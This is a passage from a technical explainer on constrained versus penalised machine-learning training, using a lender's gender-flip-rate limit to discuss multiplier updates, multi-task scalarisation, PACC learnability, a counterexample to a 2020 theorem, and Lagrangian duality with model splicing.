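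Ramirez and colleagues also timed penalised and constrained training. Updating the multiplier raised the median running time by 5.2% in the classification experiment (from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds) and by 1.6% in the sparsity experiment (from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes). Both differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. At the speeds in the sparsity experiment, seven penalised runs take about 57 minutes, while one constrained run takes about eight.

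The search gets much harder with several requirements, because changing one weight shifts the effects of the others. Trying every combination of 20 values for each of three weights would take 8,000 runs. Automatic methods can help. For example, *AutoScale* (2025) looks for good weights within a single training run, but it aims for good performance across several tasks, and a lender would need a method that aims for 1%.

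### Relaxing a requirement by lowering a weight

In the earlier toy problem, where the prediction loss was (x − 3)², a weight of 4 gave a flip rate of 1%. Lowering the weight to 3 raises the flip rate to 1.5%, but someone reviewing this change to the training code would have to retrain the model to find out how it affects applicants. If the code set a constraint on the flip rate instead, the reviewer would see the permitted rate change from 1% to 1.5%.

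Ramirez and colleagues consider this loss of accountability their most fundamental objection. One of their examples is a language model that must never produce unsafe responses. With a fixed penalty, the model might produce a few unsafe responses in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, and nobody would have written that trade-off down.

This objection is about how organisations behave more than about mathematics, and an organisation can address it without changing how it trains models. The lender could train with a penalty, write the 1% limit into its policy, and refuse to deploy any model that fails a test on new applicants. The requirement would then be as public as any constraint. The penalty weight would only be a means of meeting the limit, so nobody outside the lender would need to care about its value.

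People can also relax a constraint without saying so. Gradient methods cannot work directly with a flip rate, which is a count, so the lender would have to train on a smooth substitute, and the choice of substitute affects how strict the rule is in practice. The tolerance for violations also affects strictness. In the sparsity experiment, Ramirez and colleagues accepted a network that used 50.5% of its connections under a limit of 50%. That excess is harmless in a demonstration, but a regulator might not accept it.

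One advantage of a constraint over a policy document is that training cannot run until someone has chosen a number for the limit, whereas a penalised model can be deployed without anyone having chosen one.

### The case for penalties

Many things that people want from a model have no natural threshold. For example, the lender might want its decisions to be easy to explain, and might use the number of application fields the model relies on as a rough measure. There is no reason why 12 fields should be acceptable and 13 unacceptable. A hard limit of 12 would force the lender to reject a much more accurate model that used 13. A penalty allows the lender to trade an extra field for better accuracy, as it wants to do here. Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties suit soft preferences and proxies of this kind.

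Penalties are also simpler to use with standard training software. A constrained method adds multipliers, which fluctuate because the method estimates violations from small batches of data. The training may oscillate or diverge, and the damping that prevents this has its own settings. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that using it only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. A penalised run, however, minimises a single fixed quantity, so it can't oscillate between the model and the multipliers. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained methods do not yet work out of the box as standard optimisers do.

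A fixed penalty may also be good enough. If a training run takes eight minutes, trying seven penalty weights takes less than an hour, and a test on fresh data will show whether the model meets the requirement. A penalty is harder to justify when a single run takes weeks, or when meeting the requirement lowers accuracy so much that overshooting it makes the model useless.

### Weighted sums in multi-task learning

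Some of the best evidence for weighted sums comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, such as recognising 40 attributes of a face. The simplest approach is to add up the tasks' losses. Critics argued that the tasks interfere with each other, and they developed specialised optimisers that compute a separate gradient for each task and combine these gradients to reduce the conflict.

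Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these optimisers with the plain sum, in which every task has a weight of 1. They used three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, and gave every method standard regularisation. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum, and some were far slower. On the 40 face attributes, one optimiser took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three of the optimisers took more than a week.

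Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised optimisers had looked better in earlier work because they reduce overfitting. When Kurin and colleagues removed the explicit regularisation, the optimisers behaved much like a plain sum of the losses with a penalty on large parameters, and the plain sum could match them by stopping earlier. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, based on large experiments on language and vision. The specialised methods did not improve on what traditional optimisation of a weighted average could achieve.

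Later results are more mixed. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found that equal weights work well when the tasks are similar or easy, but fall behind specialised optimisers otherwise. On a dataset of street scenes, one of the best specialised optimisers had no clear advantage with two tasks. It gained one when they added a third task, and the advantage grew when they increased the number of object classes from 7 to 19. Well-chosen fixed weights were still competitive, but Gama and Grassi know of no method that predicts those weights accurately, and they consider a grid search impractical for many tasks.

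These experiments are good evidence that a weighted sum usually works well in a deep network despite non-convexity, but they do not test whether it will meet a requirement, because none of the tasks had a threshold. They mostly compare networks on performance across tasks, and a network with the best average over 40 attributes could still fall below a required accuracy on one of them.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied which combinations of task losses can be reached by minimising a weighted sum, using a linear network with one hidden layer shared by all tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model could, so any choice of positive weights gives the same losses. If the layer is narrower, improving one task can worsen another. For k tasks and a single hidden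 unit, the attainable combinations of losses form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and the most balanced solutions can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, which no weighted sum can reach.

They also showed that, with one hidden unit, weighted sums reach every optimal trade-off if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under some technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. It fails, for example, when the best predictions for task A are positively correlated with those for B, and B's with C's, but A's are negatively correlated with C's. Flipping any one of the three changes the sign of two correlations, so at least one negative correlation always remains. In a simplified random model, the chance that the condition holds shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

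To test this, Hu and colleagues trained 100,000 models with randomly chosen task weights to predict the torques of three joints of a robot arm. The solutions clustered where models did well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest, leaving much of the balanced middle empty. Two specialised optimisers found solutions there. A lender that requires acceptable performance on several measures at once needs this kind of balanced solution. But the proofs cover only linear networks whose hidden layer has either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues do not dispute the experiments by Xin and colleagues, and they call for a new theory to explain why weighted sums work so well in modern networks.

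They also propose making the weighted sum work by training two networks and choosing between them at random for each prediction. The expected losses then lie on the straight line between those of the two networks, so the mixture can reach trade-offs that no single network can. In the cosine example, choosing between x = 0 and x = π/2 with equal probability gives an average requirement loss of 0.5, exactly at the limit, and an average prediction loss of 0.5, compared with 0.87 for the best single solution. But half of the predictions would come from a model whose requirement loss is twice the limit.

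## What it means to learn under constraints

In the toy problems so far, the flip rate and the prediction loss were known functions, so the constrained solution was a definite number. A lender has only samples of applicants, so it cannot expect to find the best compliant model exactly. It needs a definition of a good enough answer and a rule for computing one from data. Chamon and Ribeiro proposed both in 2020, with a theorem that constraints do not make learning harder. The theorem's proof has a gap, and a later paper by Chamon, Ribeiro and two colleagues contains a counterexample with only two candidate models.

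### The population problem

Each requirement gets its own loss, its own level and its own distribution. For a model f from a class H and m requirements, the population problem is

$$P^\star=\min_{f\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\big[\ell_0(f(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[\ell_i(f(x),y)\big]\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The objective is the expected prediction loss ℓ₀ over the ordinary distribution D₀, and P* is the lowest value that any feasible model reaches. The lender might set three requirements:

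| Requirement | Distribution | Loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions do not depend on gender | all applicants | 1 if switching gender changes the decision | 0.01 |
| The model works for young applicants | applicants under 25 | 1 if the prediction is wrong | 0.15 |
| Small errors in a record do little harm | all applicants, with income misstated at random by up to 5% | 1 if the prediction is wrong | 0.14 |

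Separate distributions matter because an average over everyone can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 5% of applicants are under 25, a model could misclassify 60% of them and add only three percentage points to the overall error rate. A constraint on the error rate under the group's own distribution rules that model out.

The last row works because the misstatements are random and do not depend on the model. If an adversary picked the most damaging misstatement for each applicant, the distribution of misstatements would change with the model. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* notes that such a distribution can be hard even to sample from.

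Chamon and colleagues include a cap on the size of the parameters in the definition of H, since the lender can check it from the model alone. The lender cannot check a flip rate exactly, because the distribution is unknown.

In ordinary learning, the lender is unsure only which of the permitted models is best, but under constraints it is also unsure exactly which models are permitted. Suppose one model has a true flip rate of 0.999% and another 1.001%. Only the first complies with the 1% rule, but the lender would need about 100 million applicants to reduce the standard error of an estimated rate to 0.001 percentage points, which is how far each rate is from the limit.

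### PACC learning

Chamon and Ribeiro therefore allow a small error in both the objective and the constraints. They call a class H probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable if some learning rule does the following for every tolerance ε, every failure probability δ and every choice of distributions. Given N(ε, δ) samples from each distribution, it returns a model f in H that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies both

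$$\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\big[\ell_0(f(x),y)\big]\le P^\star+\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[\ell_i(f(x),y)\big]\le c_i+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i.$$

(Their definition also covers requirements on individual cases.)

The condition on the objective compares the model with the best feasible model, not the best model overall, so a model can meet it while violating the constraint. Of the lender's two models from earlier, the first has 10% errors and a 3% flip rate, and the second has 12% errors and a 0.8% flip rate. If these are the only candidates, P* is 0.12. The first model easily meets the condition on the objective because breaking the rule makes it more accurate, and an ordinary PAC learner would return it. Feasibility therefore has to be a separate condition, and the same model has to meet both. A model that rejects every applicant has a flip rate of zero, but it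 would usually fail the condition on the objective.

The tolerance applies to the requirement too, so with ε = 0.001, the lender may get a model with a flip rate of 1.1%. If 1% is a strict legal limit, the lender can set the level at 0.9%, but then the guarantee compares the model's accuracy with that of the best model with a flip rate of at most 0.9%.

N depends on ε and δ but not on the distributions, so a lender could in principle work out how much data it needs before collecting any. However, "every choice of distributions" must mean every choice for which some model in H meets the requirements, because no amount of data will produce such a model if none exists.

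A PACC learnable class is also PAC learnable. If each level c is the largest value its loss can take, every model is feasible, and the condition on the objective becomes the ordinary PAC condition.

Near-PACC learning weakens the condition on the objective by a fixed amount ε₀:

| | Prediction loss at most | Each requirement loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | best of all models + ε | no condition |
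| PACC | best feasible model + ε | level + ε |
| Near-PACC | best feasible model + ε₀ + ε | level + ε |

If ε₀ is 0.02, the model may stay two percentage points less accurate than the best feasible one however much data the lender collects, but its flip rate still comes within any chosen tolerance of the limit. This accuracy gap can remain because a class of models, such as neural networks of a given size, can only approximate the best function. Ordinary learning theory can treat this approximation error separately from sampling error. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that constraints link the two, because an approximation of the best function must also satisfy the constraints.

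A near-PACC guarantee is useful only if ε₀ is small. When ε₀ is as large as the largest possible loss, the condition on the objective excludes nothing, so the guarantee covers only feasibility.

The later paper by Chamon and colleagues also makes the condition on the objective two-sided, so the loss must be within ε₀ + ε of P*. A model with a loss far below P* must have broken a limit, though perhaps only slightly.

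### The sample version of the problem

The natural learning rule replaces every expectation with a sample average:

$$\min_{f\in H}\;\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{n=1}^{N_0}\ell_0(f(x_n),y_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{n=1}^{N_i}\ell_i(f(x_n),y_n)\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where each average uses samples from its own distribution. This is empirical constrained risk minimisation. The lender looks for the most accurate model on past applicants among those whose decision changes for at most 1% of past applicants.

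Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem states that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable if and only if it is PAC learnable, and that this rule is a PACC learner for it. The number of samples it needs from each distribution is a constant times

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where d is the VC dimension. The same expression describes how much data ordinary PAC learning needs.

With d = 10, a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the expression is about 130,000. Halving the tolerance quadruples it. Because the samples must come from each distribution, a requirement for a small group can take a lot of data. If 5% of applicants are under 25, the lender needs data on about 2.6 million applicants to get 130,000 who are under 25. The number of requirements matters much less. The proof allows a separate chance of failure for each one, which replaces log(1/δ) with roughly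 log((m + 1)/δ). For 20 requirements, this raises the 130,000 by just under a quarter.

When Chamon and Ribeiro call constrained learning "as hard as" ordinary learning, they are comparing the amount of data required, not the difficulty of the computation.

### A counterexample with two models

Chamon and colleagues later constructed a problem on which this rule fails with any amount of data. The problem has two candidate models of the form θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, A with parameters (1, 1) and B with parameters (1, 0). A class of two models is PAC learnable.

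The objective is the average absolute value of the output. Half of the inputs are (τ, −τ), where τ is drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. The other half are (0, α), where α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/4.

| Model | Average size on inputs (τ, −τ) | Average size on inputs (0, α) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| B = (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

A is the better model. There are also two constraints. On inputs (−1, τ), the average output must be at most −1, and on inputs (−τ, 1), it must be at most 1. Since τ averages to zero, these conditions reduce to

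$$\theta_1\ge 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_2\le 1.$$

Both models satisfy them, so the solution of the population problem is A and P* is 1/16.

On a sample, the average of τ is some number τ̄ that is close to zero but not equal to it. The conditions become

$$\theta_1\ge 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_2\le 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_1.$$

For model A, the constraints require 1 ≥ 1 + τ̄ and 1 ≤ 1 + τ̄, so A satisfies them only if τ̄ is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a continuous random number. Model B always satisfies them, because its conditions are 1 ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ 1 + τ̄. The rule therefore returns B, which has twice the loss of A. More data brings τ̄ closer to zero but never makes it exactly zero, so the error of 1/16 remains however large the sample is. (The paper gives the fixed error ε₀ as 3/8, but the two losses differ by 1/16.) Without the constraints, empirical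 risk minimisation would almost certainly pick A once the sample was large enough.

If A were the only candidate, the sample problem would almost surely have no solution, even though the population problem has one. Chamon and colleagues warn that strict requirements can have this effect.

The near-certain failure depends on both constraints using the same draws of τ, so that any deviation violates one of them. With independent draws, A would fail at least one constraint three times out of four, and with only one constraint it would fail half the time. But a PACC learner must succeed with probability 1 − δ for every δ, so a failure rate that stays at one half still contradicts the theorem.

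The lender can face the same problem. If the best model has a true flip rate of exactly 1%, its measured rate on a large sample will be above 1% about half the time, whether the sample has ten thousand applicants or ten million.

### The gap in the 2020 proof

The feasibility part of the proof is sound. The model the rule returns meets every constraint on the sample, so by uniform convergence its true requirement losses are at most c + ε.

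Chamon and Ribeiro write that near-optimality in the objective follows "immediately" from uniform convergence. In ordinary learning it does, by the earlier argument for empirical risk minimisation. But that argument requires the chosen model's sample loss to be no higher than the best model's, which holds only because the rule could have selected the best model.

Under constraints, the rule can choose the best feasible model only if that model also meets the constraints on the sample. Uniform convergence guarantees only that the model's requirement loss on the sample is at most c + ε, while the rule requires it to be at most c. In the counterexample, A exceeds the limit on one constraint or the other, so the rule excludes A without comparing its loss with B's.

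The published reviews of Chamon and Ribeiro's paper do not mention this gap, though one reviewer asked in what precise sense the two kinds of learning are equivalent.

### Why room to spare helps

If the best feasible model is comfortably inside the limits, sampling noise rarely excludes it. But if a constraint affects the solution, the best model is usually right at the limit, because moving closer to the limit improves accuracy. The lender then needs another model that is nearly as good and slightly further inside.

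Strict feasibility provides one, if the class also contains intermediate models. Suppose some model meets every constraint with a margin ξ, meaning that each of its requirement losses is at most c − ξ. Suppose also that models can be blended so that the losses of a blend are no worse than the weighted average of the losses of its parts. Give weight t to the strictly feasible model and 1 − t to the best feasible one. The blend's requirement losses are then at most c − tξ, and its prediction loss is at most P* + tB, where B is the largest possible loss. If the sampling error is at most ζ, a weight of t = ζ/ξ is enough for the blend to pass on the sample. The rule therefore returns a model with an expected loss of at most

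$$P^\star+\frac{B\,\zeta}{\xi}+2\zeta,$$

which approaches P* as the sample grows. A smaller margin makes this slower, because the blend has to include more of the strictly feasible model.

Enlarging the class in the counterexample shows that both conditions are necessary. Neither A nor B has any slack in the first constraint, because θ₁ is 1 for both. Adding every model (1, t) with t between 0 and 1 fills the gap between them but adds no slack. When τ̄ is positive, the first constraint is 1 ≥ 1 + τ̄t, which only B satisfies, so the rule still fails half the time. If θ₁ may also take any value up to 1.1, some models are strictly feasible, and the rule can choose (1 + τ̄, 1) whenever τ̄ is positive and no larger than 0.1. This model's expected loss is 1/16 + τ̄/8, which approaches P* as the sample grows.

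A margin is also not enough without intermediate models. Suppose the lender has only two models, one with 10% errors and a flip rate of exactly 1%, and another with 12% errors and a flip rate of 0.8%. The second is strictly feasible, but noise still excludes the first about half the time, leaving the lender with 12% errors.

Chamon and colleagues assume both conditions in their theory. Some model must be strictly feasible, and the class must contain a close approximation to every average of its models. Large neural networks may come close to meeting the second condition because they can approximate a wide range of functions. A failure as complete as the one in the counterexample is therefore less likely for such a network than for a short list of fixed candidates.

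### Loosening the constraints on the sample

The lender could instead allow for sampling error by replacing each level c on the sample with c + ζ. If every sample average is within ζ of its true value, the best feasible model satisfies the relaxed constraints. The ordinary argument then applies again, so the chosen model's expected loss is at most P* + 2ζ.

In the counterexample, loosening both constraints by 0.1 lets A pass whenever τ̄ is between −0.1 and 0.1. With 10 draws, noise still excludes A more than a quarter of the time, but with 100 draws this happens only about once in 2,000 times.

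Most of the 2020 theorem also still holds with the loosened rule. The chosen model's requirement losses are at most c + 2ζ, and ζ shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the distributions. Under the original one-sided definition, the loosened rule is therefore a PACC learner for any class with a finite VC dimension. The population problem must have a feasible model, but no margin is needed. PAC and PACC learning are still equivalent in this sense, but the lender has to use a different rule from the theorem's.

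Loosening the constraint weakens the guarantee on the requirement. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and a million applicants, the bound quoted earlier gives a ζ of about 1.2 percentage points. Under a 1% rule, the lender would accept any model with a flip rate of up to 2.2% on the sample, and could only guarantee a true rate below about 3.5%. With the original constraint, it could guarantee a true rate below 2.2%. The actual sampling error is probably much smaller than this bound, but Chamon and colleagues note that tight estimates of it are rarely available.

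They also object that loosening can admit models with a much lower loss than P*, which violates the two-sided condition in their definition. If the more accurate of the lender's two models had a flip rate of 1.001%, it would break the rule, and P* would be 12%. A learner using the loosened rule would still choose that model, with its loss of 10%, until the sample was large enough to detect the violation. For convex problems, the size of the loosening limits how far the loss can fall below P*, but non-convex problems have no such general limit.

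No other rule can avoid this difficulty with a fixed amount of data. If the more accurate model's flip rate is exactly 1%, P* is 10% and the lender must choose that model. At 1.001%, P* is 12% and the lender must choose the other one. A sample of a few thousand applicants looks practically the same in both cases. A larger sample can separate them, but the same problem arises at 1.0001%. The two-sided condition therefore cannot hold for these two models with one sample size for all distributions if ε is small and there is no fixed error ε₀. The one-sided condition can, because it does not penalise a loss below P*.

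### Guarantees that depend on the distribution

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, argue that earlier guarantees for constrained learning depend on the distributions even where their definitions suggest otherwise. This is because the sample size depends on the margin ξ, the amount of room the requirements leave, which varies with the population.

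Universal PACC learnability has been proposed as a weaker notion. The learning rule must still work for every choice of distributions, using only samples from them, but the sample size it needs may differ between choices. For the lender, this means that enough data will eventually work for its own population, but it may not be able to calculate in advance how much is enough, whereas under a distribution-free guarantee the same number of applicants is enough for any population.

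One step in their analysis shows how strong the dependence can be. For a strictly feasible model to keep at least half of its margin on the sample, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{8M^2}{\xi^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}$$

samples from each distribution, where M is a bound on the size of the losses. Suppose the only requirement is an error rate of at most 15% for applicants under 25, and take M = 1 and δ = 0.05. If some model has an error rate of 5% for this group, the margin is 0.10 and about 2,400 young applicants are enough. If the best achievable rate is 14%, the margin is 0.01 and the formula gives about 240,000. The lender does not know which case applies until it has data.

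Rahimi and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating the optimal value P* also depends on the margin ξ. It multiplies the sampling error by 1 + 4M/ξ, which, for M = 1, is 41 at a margin of 0.10 and 401 at 0.01.

If the lender can assume a minimum margin, one sample size is enough for every population with at least that margin. Some requirements have a known margin. A model that ignores recorded gender has a flip rate of zero in any population, so if the class contains such a model, a 1% limit on the flip rate always leaves a margin of one percentage point. A limit on the error rate among young applicants has no such guaranteed margin, because that rate depends on how predictable their repayments are.

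The existing bounds depend on the margin, as Rahimi and colleagues say, but not every guarantee for constrained learning does. Their definition has the same one-sided condition on the objective as the 2020 definition, and the loosened rule satisfies that condition without any margin when the VC dimension is finite. They also prove that no distribution-free sample size exists for the class they study, a family of kernel models flexible enough to approximate practically any function. However, this is because the class has unlimited flexibility, which is an obstacle even without constraints.

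Under the loosened rule, the lender still has to solve a constrained problem on the sample, and for a neural network that problem is usually non-convex. Rahimi and colleagues, like Chamon and Ribeiro, therefore turn to rules based on the dual problem, and the guarantees for those rules do use the margin.

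## How duality turns constraints into adjustable weights

Duality theory replaces one constrained problem with a series of penalised ones. The lender trains a model with some weight on each requirement, measures how far the model is from each limit, adjusts the weights and trains again. Ordinary training software is enough for this, but the procedure solves the original problem only if the duality gap is small. The gap can be large even in a problem with one variable, but for rich enough classes of models it can be exactly zero, even when the losses are not convex. The zero-gap result is the main theoretical support for constrained learning, and it also weakens one of the arguments against fixed penalties.

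### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian is the prediction loss L plus each constraint's excess over its level, times a multiplier λᵢ that cannot be negative:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=L(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\big(R_i(\theta)-c_i\big).$$

With the multipliers held fixed, minimising the Lagrangian is the same as training with a fixed penalty, because the terms −λᵢcᵢ do not depend on the model. The lowest value the Lagrangian reaches at given multipliers is the dual function,

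$$d(\lambda)=\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda),$$

and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that make d(λ) as large as possible.

The dual problem maximises a minimum because that minimum, d(λ), is always a lower bound on P\*, the lowest loss any feasible model reaches. A feasible model has no positive excess, so its Lagrangian is at most its prediction loss. The constrained solution is feasible and has loss P\*, so the minimum of the Lagrangian over all models is at most P\*. Maximising d(λ) gives the highest of these lower bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and P\*.

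In the toy problem from earlier, the prediction loss is (x − 3)² and the limit is x ≤ 1, so P\* is 4. The Lagrangian (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1) is lowest at x = 3 − λ/2, which gives

$$d(\lambda)=2\lambda-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}.$$

This is 0 at λ = 0, 3 at λ = 2 and 4 at λ = 4, after which it falls. Its peak equals P\*, so there is no duality gap, and the best multiplier is 4, the same weight that matched the constraint earlier.

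The best multiplier also measures how quickly the best loss falls as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best loss from 4 to 3.61, close to the drop of 0.4 that a multiplier of 4 predicts. Chamon and Ribeiro use this sensitivity to judge how hard a constraint is to satisfy. A lender that sees a large multiplier knows that the requirement is making the model much less accurate.

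### Why the multipliers are easy to adjust

Suppose the lender's only candidates are the two models from earlier, one with 10% errors and a 3% flip rate, the other with 12% errors and a 0.8% flip rate. The flip rate limit is 1%, so the first model's excess is 2 percentage points and the second's is −0.2. Their Lagrangians are straight lines in the multiplier λ, 10 + 2λ and 12 − 0.2λ, and the dual function is the lower of the two at each λ.

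| Multiplier | First model | Second model | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 11.9 | 11 |
| 0.909 | 11.82 | 11.82 | 11.82 |
| 2 | 14 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Adding models to the class only adds lines. The lower edge of any set of lines can only bend downwards, so the dual function is concave. This is true even for a neural network whose losses are highly non-convex in its parameters, because the parameters only determine which lines exist. A concave function has no false peaks, so continuing to move uphill leads to the maximum. The difficulty is in computing d(λ), since each value requires training a model to the minimum.

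Training also shows which way is uphill. In the table, the first model is the minimiser at λ = 0.5 and the dual function rises there with a slope of 2, which is that model's excess. At λ = 2 the slope is −0.2, the excess of the second model. To see why this holds in general, let θ be a minimiser at λ. The same model is still available at any other multipliers λ′, so

$$d(\lambda')\le \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda')=d(\lambda)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\lambda'_i-\lambda_i)\,\big(R_i(\theta)-c_i\big).$$

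The right-hand side is a flat surface that touches the dual function at λ and is never below it, so wherever the dual function has a gradient, that gradient equals the vector of excesses. At a kink, such as λ = 0.909, the two models tie and the excess of either can serve as a direction.

### The algorithm

Chamon and colleagues turn these two facts into a training procedure:

1. Set every multiplier to zero.
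2. Train a model to minimise the Lagrangian on the sample at the current multipliers, at least approximately.
3. Measure the model's excess on each constraint.
4. Add the excess times a step size η to each multiplier, and reset any negative multiplier to zero.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 is the earlier rule for adjusting a weight during training, and it amounts to gradient ascent on the dual function. It raises the weight on a violated constraint and lowers the weight on a slack one. With three requirements, one trained model is enough to determine which way to adjust all three weights, so there is no need to try thousands of combinations.

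For counts such as the flip rate, Chamon and colleagues use a steep but smooth substitute in step 2. They still use the true count to measure the excess, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as the real rate is too high, even if the smooth version is within the limit.

The method also depends on step 2 getting close to the minimum. Chamon and Ribeiro assume that it does, to within some error ρ, and cite evidence that gradient descent finds good solutions for neural networks. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it for a particular large network. If training stops at a poor local minimum, the measured excess may not be the slope of the dual function, and the value of the Lagrangian there may not be a lower bound on P\*.

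### A problem with a large gap

The climb always leads to the top of the dual function, but the top can be far below P\*. In the cosine example, where the prediction loss is cos x and sin x may not exceed 0.5, the Lagrangian is lowest at one end of the interval or the other. Its value is 1 − 0.5λ at x = 0 and 0.5λ at x = π/2, so

$$d(\lambda)=\min\{\,1-0.5\lambda,\;0.5\lambda\,\}.$$

The dual function peaks at λ = 1, where its value is 0.5. The true constrained value is 0.866, so the gap is 0.366. A lender who used the dual value to estimate the achievable loss would be far too optimistic. At the peak, one minimiser is 0.5 over the limit and the other is 0.5 under it.

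The dual value of 0.5 is also the average prediction loss from choosing at random between the two ends with equal probability. When some model is strictly feasible, the dual value is the best average loss that a random mixture of models can achieve while meeting the constraints on average. For the lender, using the first model for one applicant in 11, chosen at random, and the second for the rest gives a flip rate of exactly 1% and an error rate of 11.82%, which is the dual value in the table. The best single compliant model has an error rate of 12%, so the gap is 0.18 percentage points.

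One way to close a duality gap is to change the Lagrangian. Rahimi and colleagues note that augmented Lagrangian methods restore strong duality in non-convex problems. In the cosine example, adding a penalty of 2.5(sin x − 0.5)² is enough. With a multiplier of 0.577, the Lagrangian's lowest value is then 0.866, at the constrained solution. The drawback, they point out, is that someone has to tune the size of the penalty. The other way is to use a class of models in which single models already achieve whatever mixtures do.

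### Splicing two classifiers

Suppose the lender uses both of its models but chooses between them without randomness. The first model decides if the last digit of an applicant's reported income, in cents, is odd, and the second decides if it is even. The digit is unrelated to repayment or gender, so each model contributes half of its usual mistakes and flips. The combined error rate is 5% + 6% = 11%, and the combined flip rate is 1.5% + 0.4% = 1.9%.

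The result is a single classifier that always gives the same applicant the same answer, with losses halfway between those of the original two. If the lender uses more digits and sends one applicant in 11 to the first model, the flip rate is 1% and the error rate is 11.82%. This fixed classifier achieves the dual value, so there is no longer a gap.

Real data may not contain such a convenient digit. A theorem by Lyapunov shows that none is needed, provided the distribution has no atoms, meaning that no single record has a positive probability. For any region of possible records, list how much of each model's prediction loss and of each of its requirement losses arises inside that region. Lyapunov's theorem says that the lists obtainable from all possible regions form a convex set. The empty region gives a list of zeros and the region containing everything gives the full losses. So for any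 fraction t, some region accounts for exactly t of every loss of both models at once. Using the first model inside that region and the second outside it gives

$$R_i(\text{splice})=t\,R_i(\text{first})+(1-t)\,R_i(\text{second})$$

for every requirement loss, and the same for the prediction loss. (For the flip rate, the region must ignore recorded gender, so that an applicant and the gender-switched copy get the same model.)

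Chamon and colleagues use this to prove that the gap is zero for non-convex losses when the class contains every such splice. The argument can be drawn on a graph with the requirement loss on the horizontal axis and the prediction loss on the vertical axis, where the shaded region contains every point that some model matches or beats on both losses. Splicing makes this region convex. The point (c, P\*) is on its edge, because otherwise some model would have a lower prediction loss at the same limit. Since the region is convex, a straight line passes through that point with the whole region on one side. Strict feasibility guarantees that this line is not vertical. If its slope is −λ, no model's Lagrangian at λ is below P\*, so the dual value is at least P\*. The dual value can never exceed P\*, so the two are equal.

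Atoms matter because they can't be split between regions. If a fifth of applicants had identical records, every region would contain all of them or none. Records with only a few yes-or-no fields have large atoms, while records that include an exact income come close to having none. The proof also assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, such as repaid or not repaid. Chamon and colleagues extend it to numerical outcomes by dividing their range into ever finer bins, under an extra continuity assumption.

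Splicing is unnecessary when each loss is a convex function of the model's output, as squared error is, because averaging the outputs of two models then gives losses no worse than the average of theirs. Chamon and Ribeiro's 2020 results rely on this condition, which is much weaker than convexity in the parameters, a property neural networks lack. Error rates and flip rates are counts, so they are not convex in the output and still need the splicing argument.

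A splice meets the requirement only on average. One applicant in 11 still faces a model with a 3% flip rate, and which applicants those are depends on something arbitrary, such as a digit. Splicing can't help in the cosine example, because its "models" are single numbers with no inputs to divide between them.

### How large the error can be

A network of fixed size cannot represent every splice or average of its models, and the lender has only a sample. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon and colleagues bound the combined effect of both limitations. Their theorem has four assumptions:

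- Every loss is between 0 and B, and it changes by at most M times the change in the model's output.
- For every model in the class, each sample average is within ζ of its true value.
- For every function that is an average of models in the class, or a limit of such averages, some model in the class is within ν of it on average over the inputs.
- Some model meets every constraint on the population with a margin of Mν + ξ, and some model meets every constraint on the sample with a margin of ξ.

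In addition, either the losses must be convex in the output or the conditions for splicing must hold. Then, with high probability, the sample dual value D̂ satisfies

$$|P^\star-\hat D|\le(1+\Delta)(M\nu+\zeta).$$

By the same theorem, at least one model that minimises the sample Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers exceeds no limit by more than ζ. Δ is the largest sum of the optimal multipliers across three versions of the dual problem: one on the population, one on the sample and one over the enlarged class with slightly tightened limits.

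The bound adds up three possible sources of error. The first is the duality gap over the enlarged class, which contains all the averages. This gap is zero.

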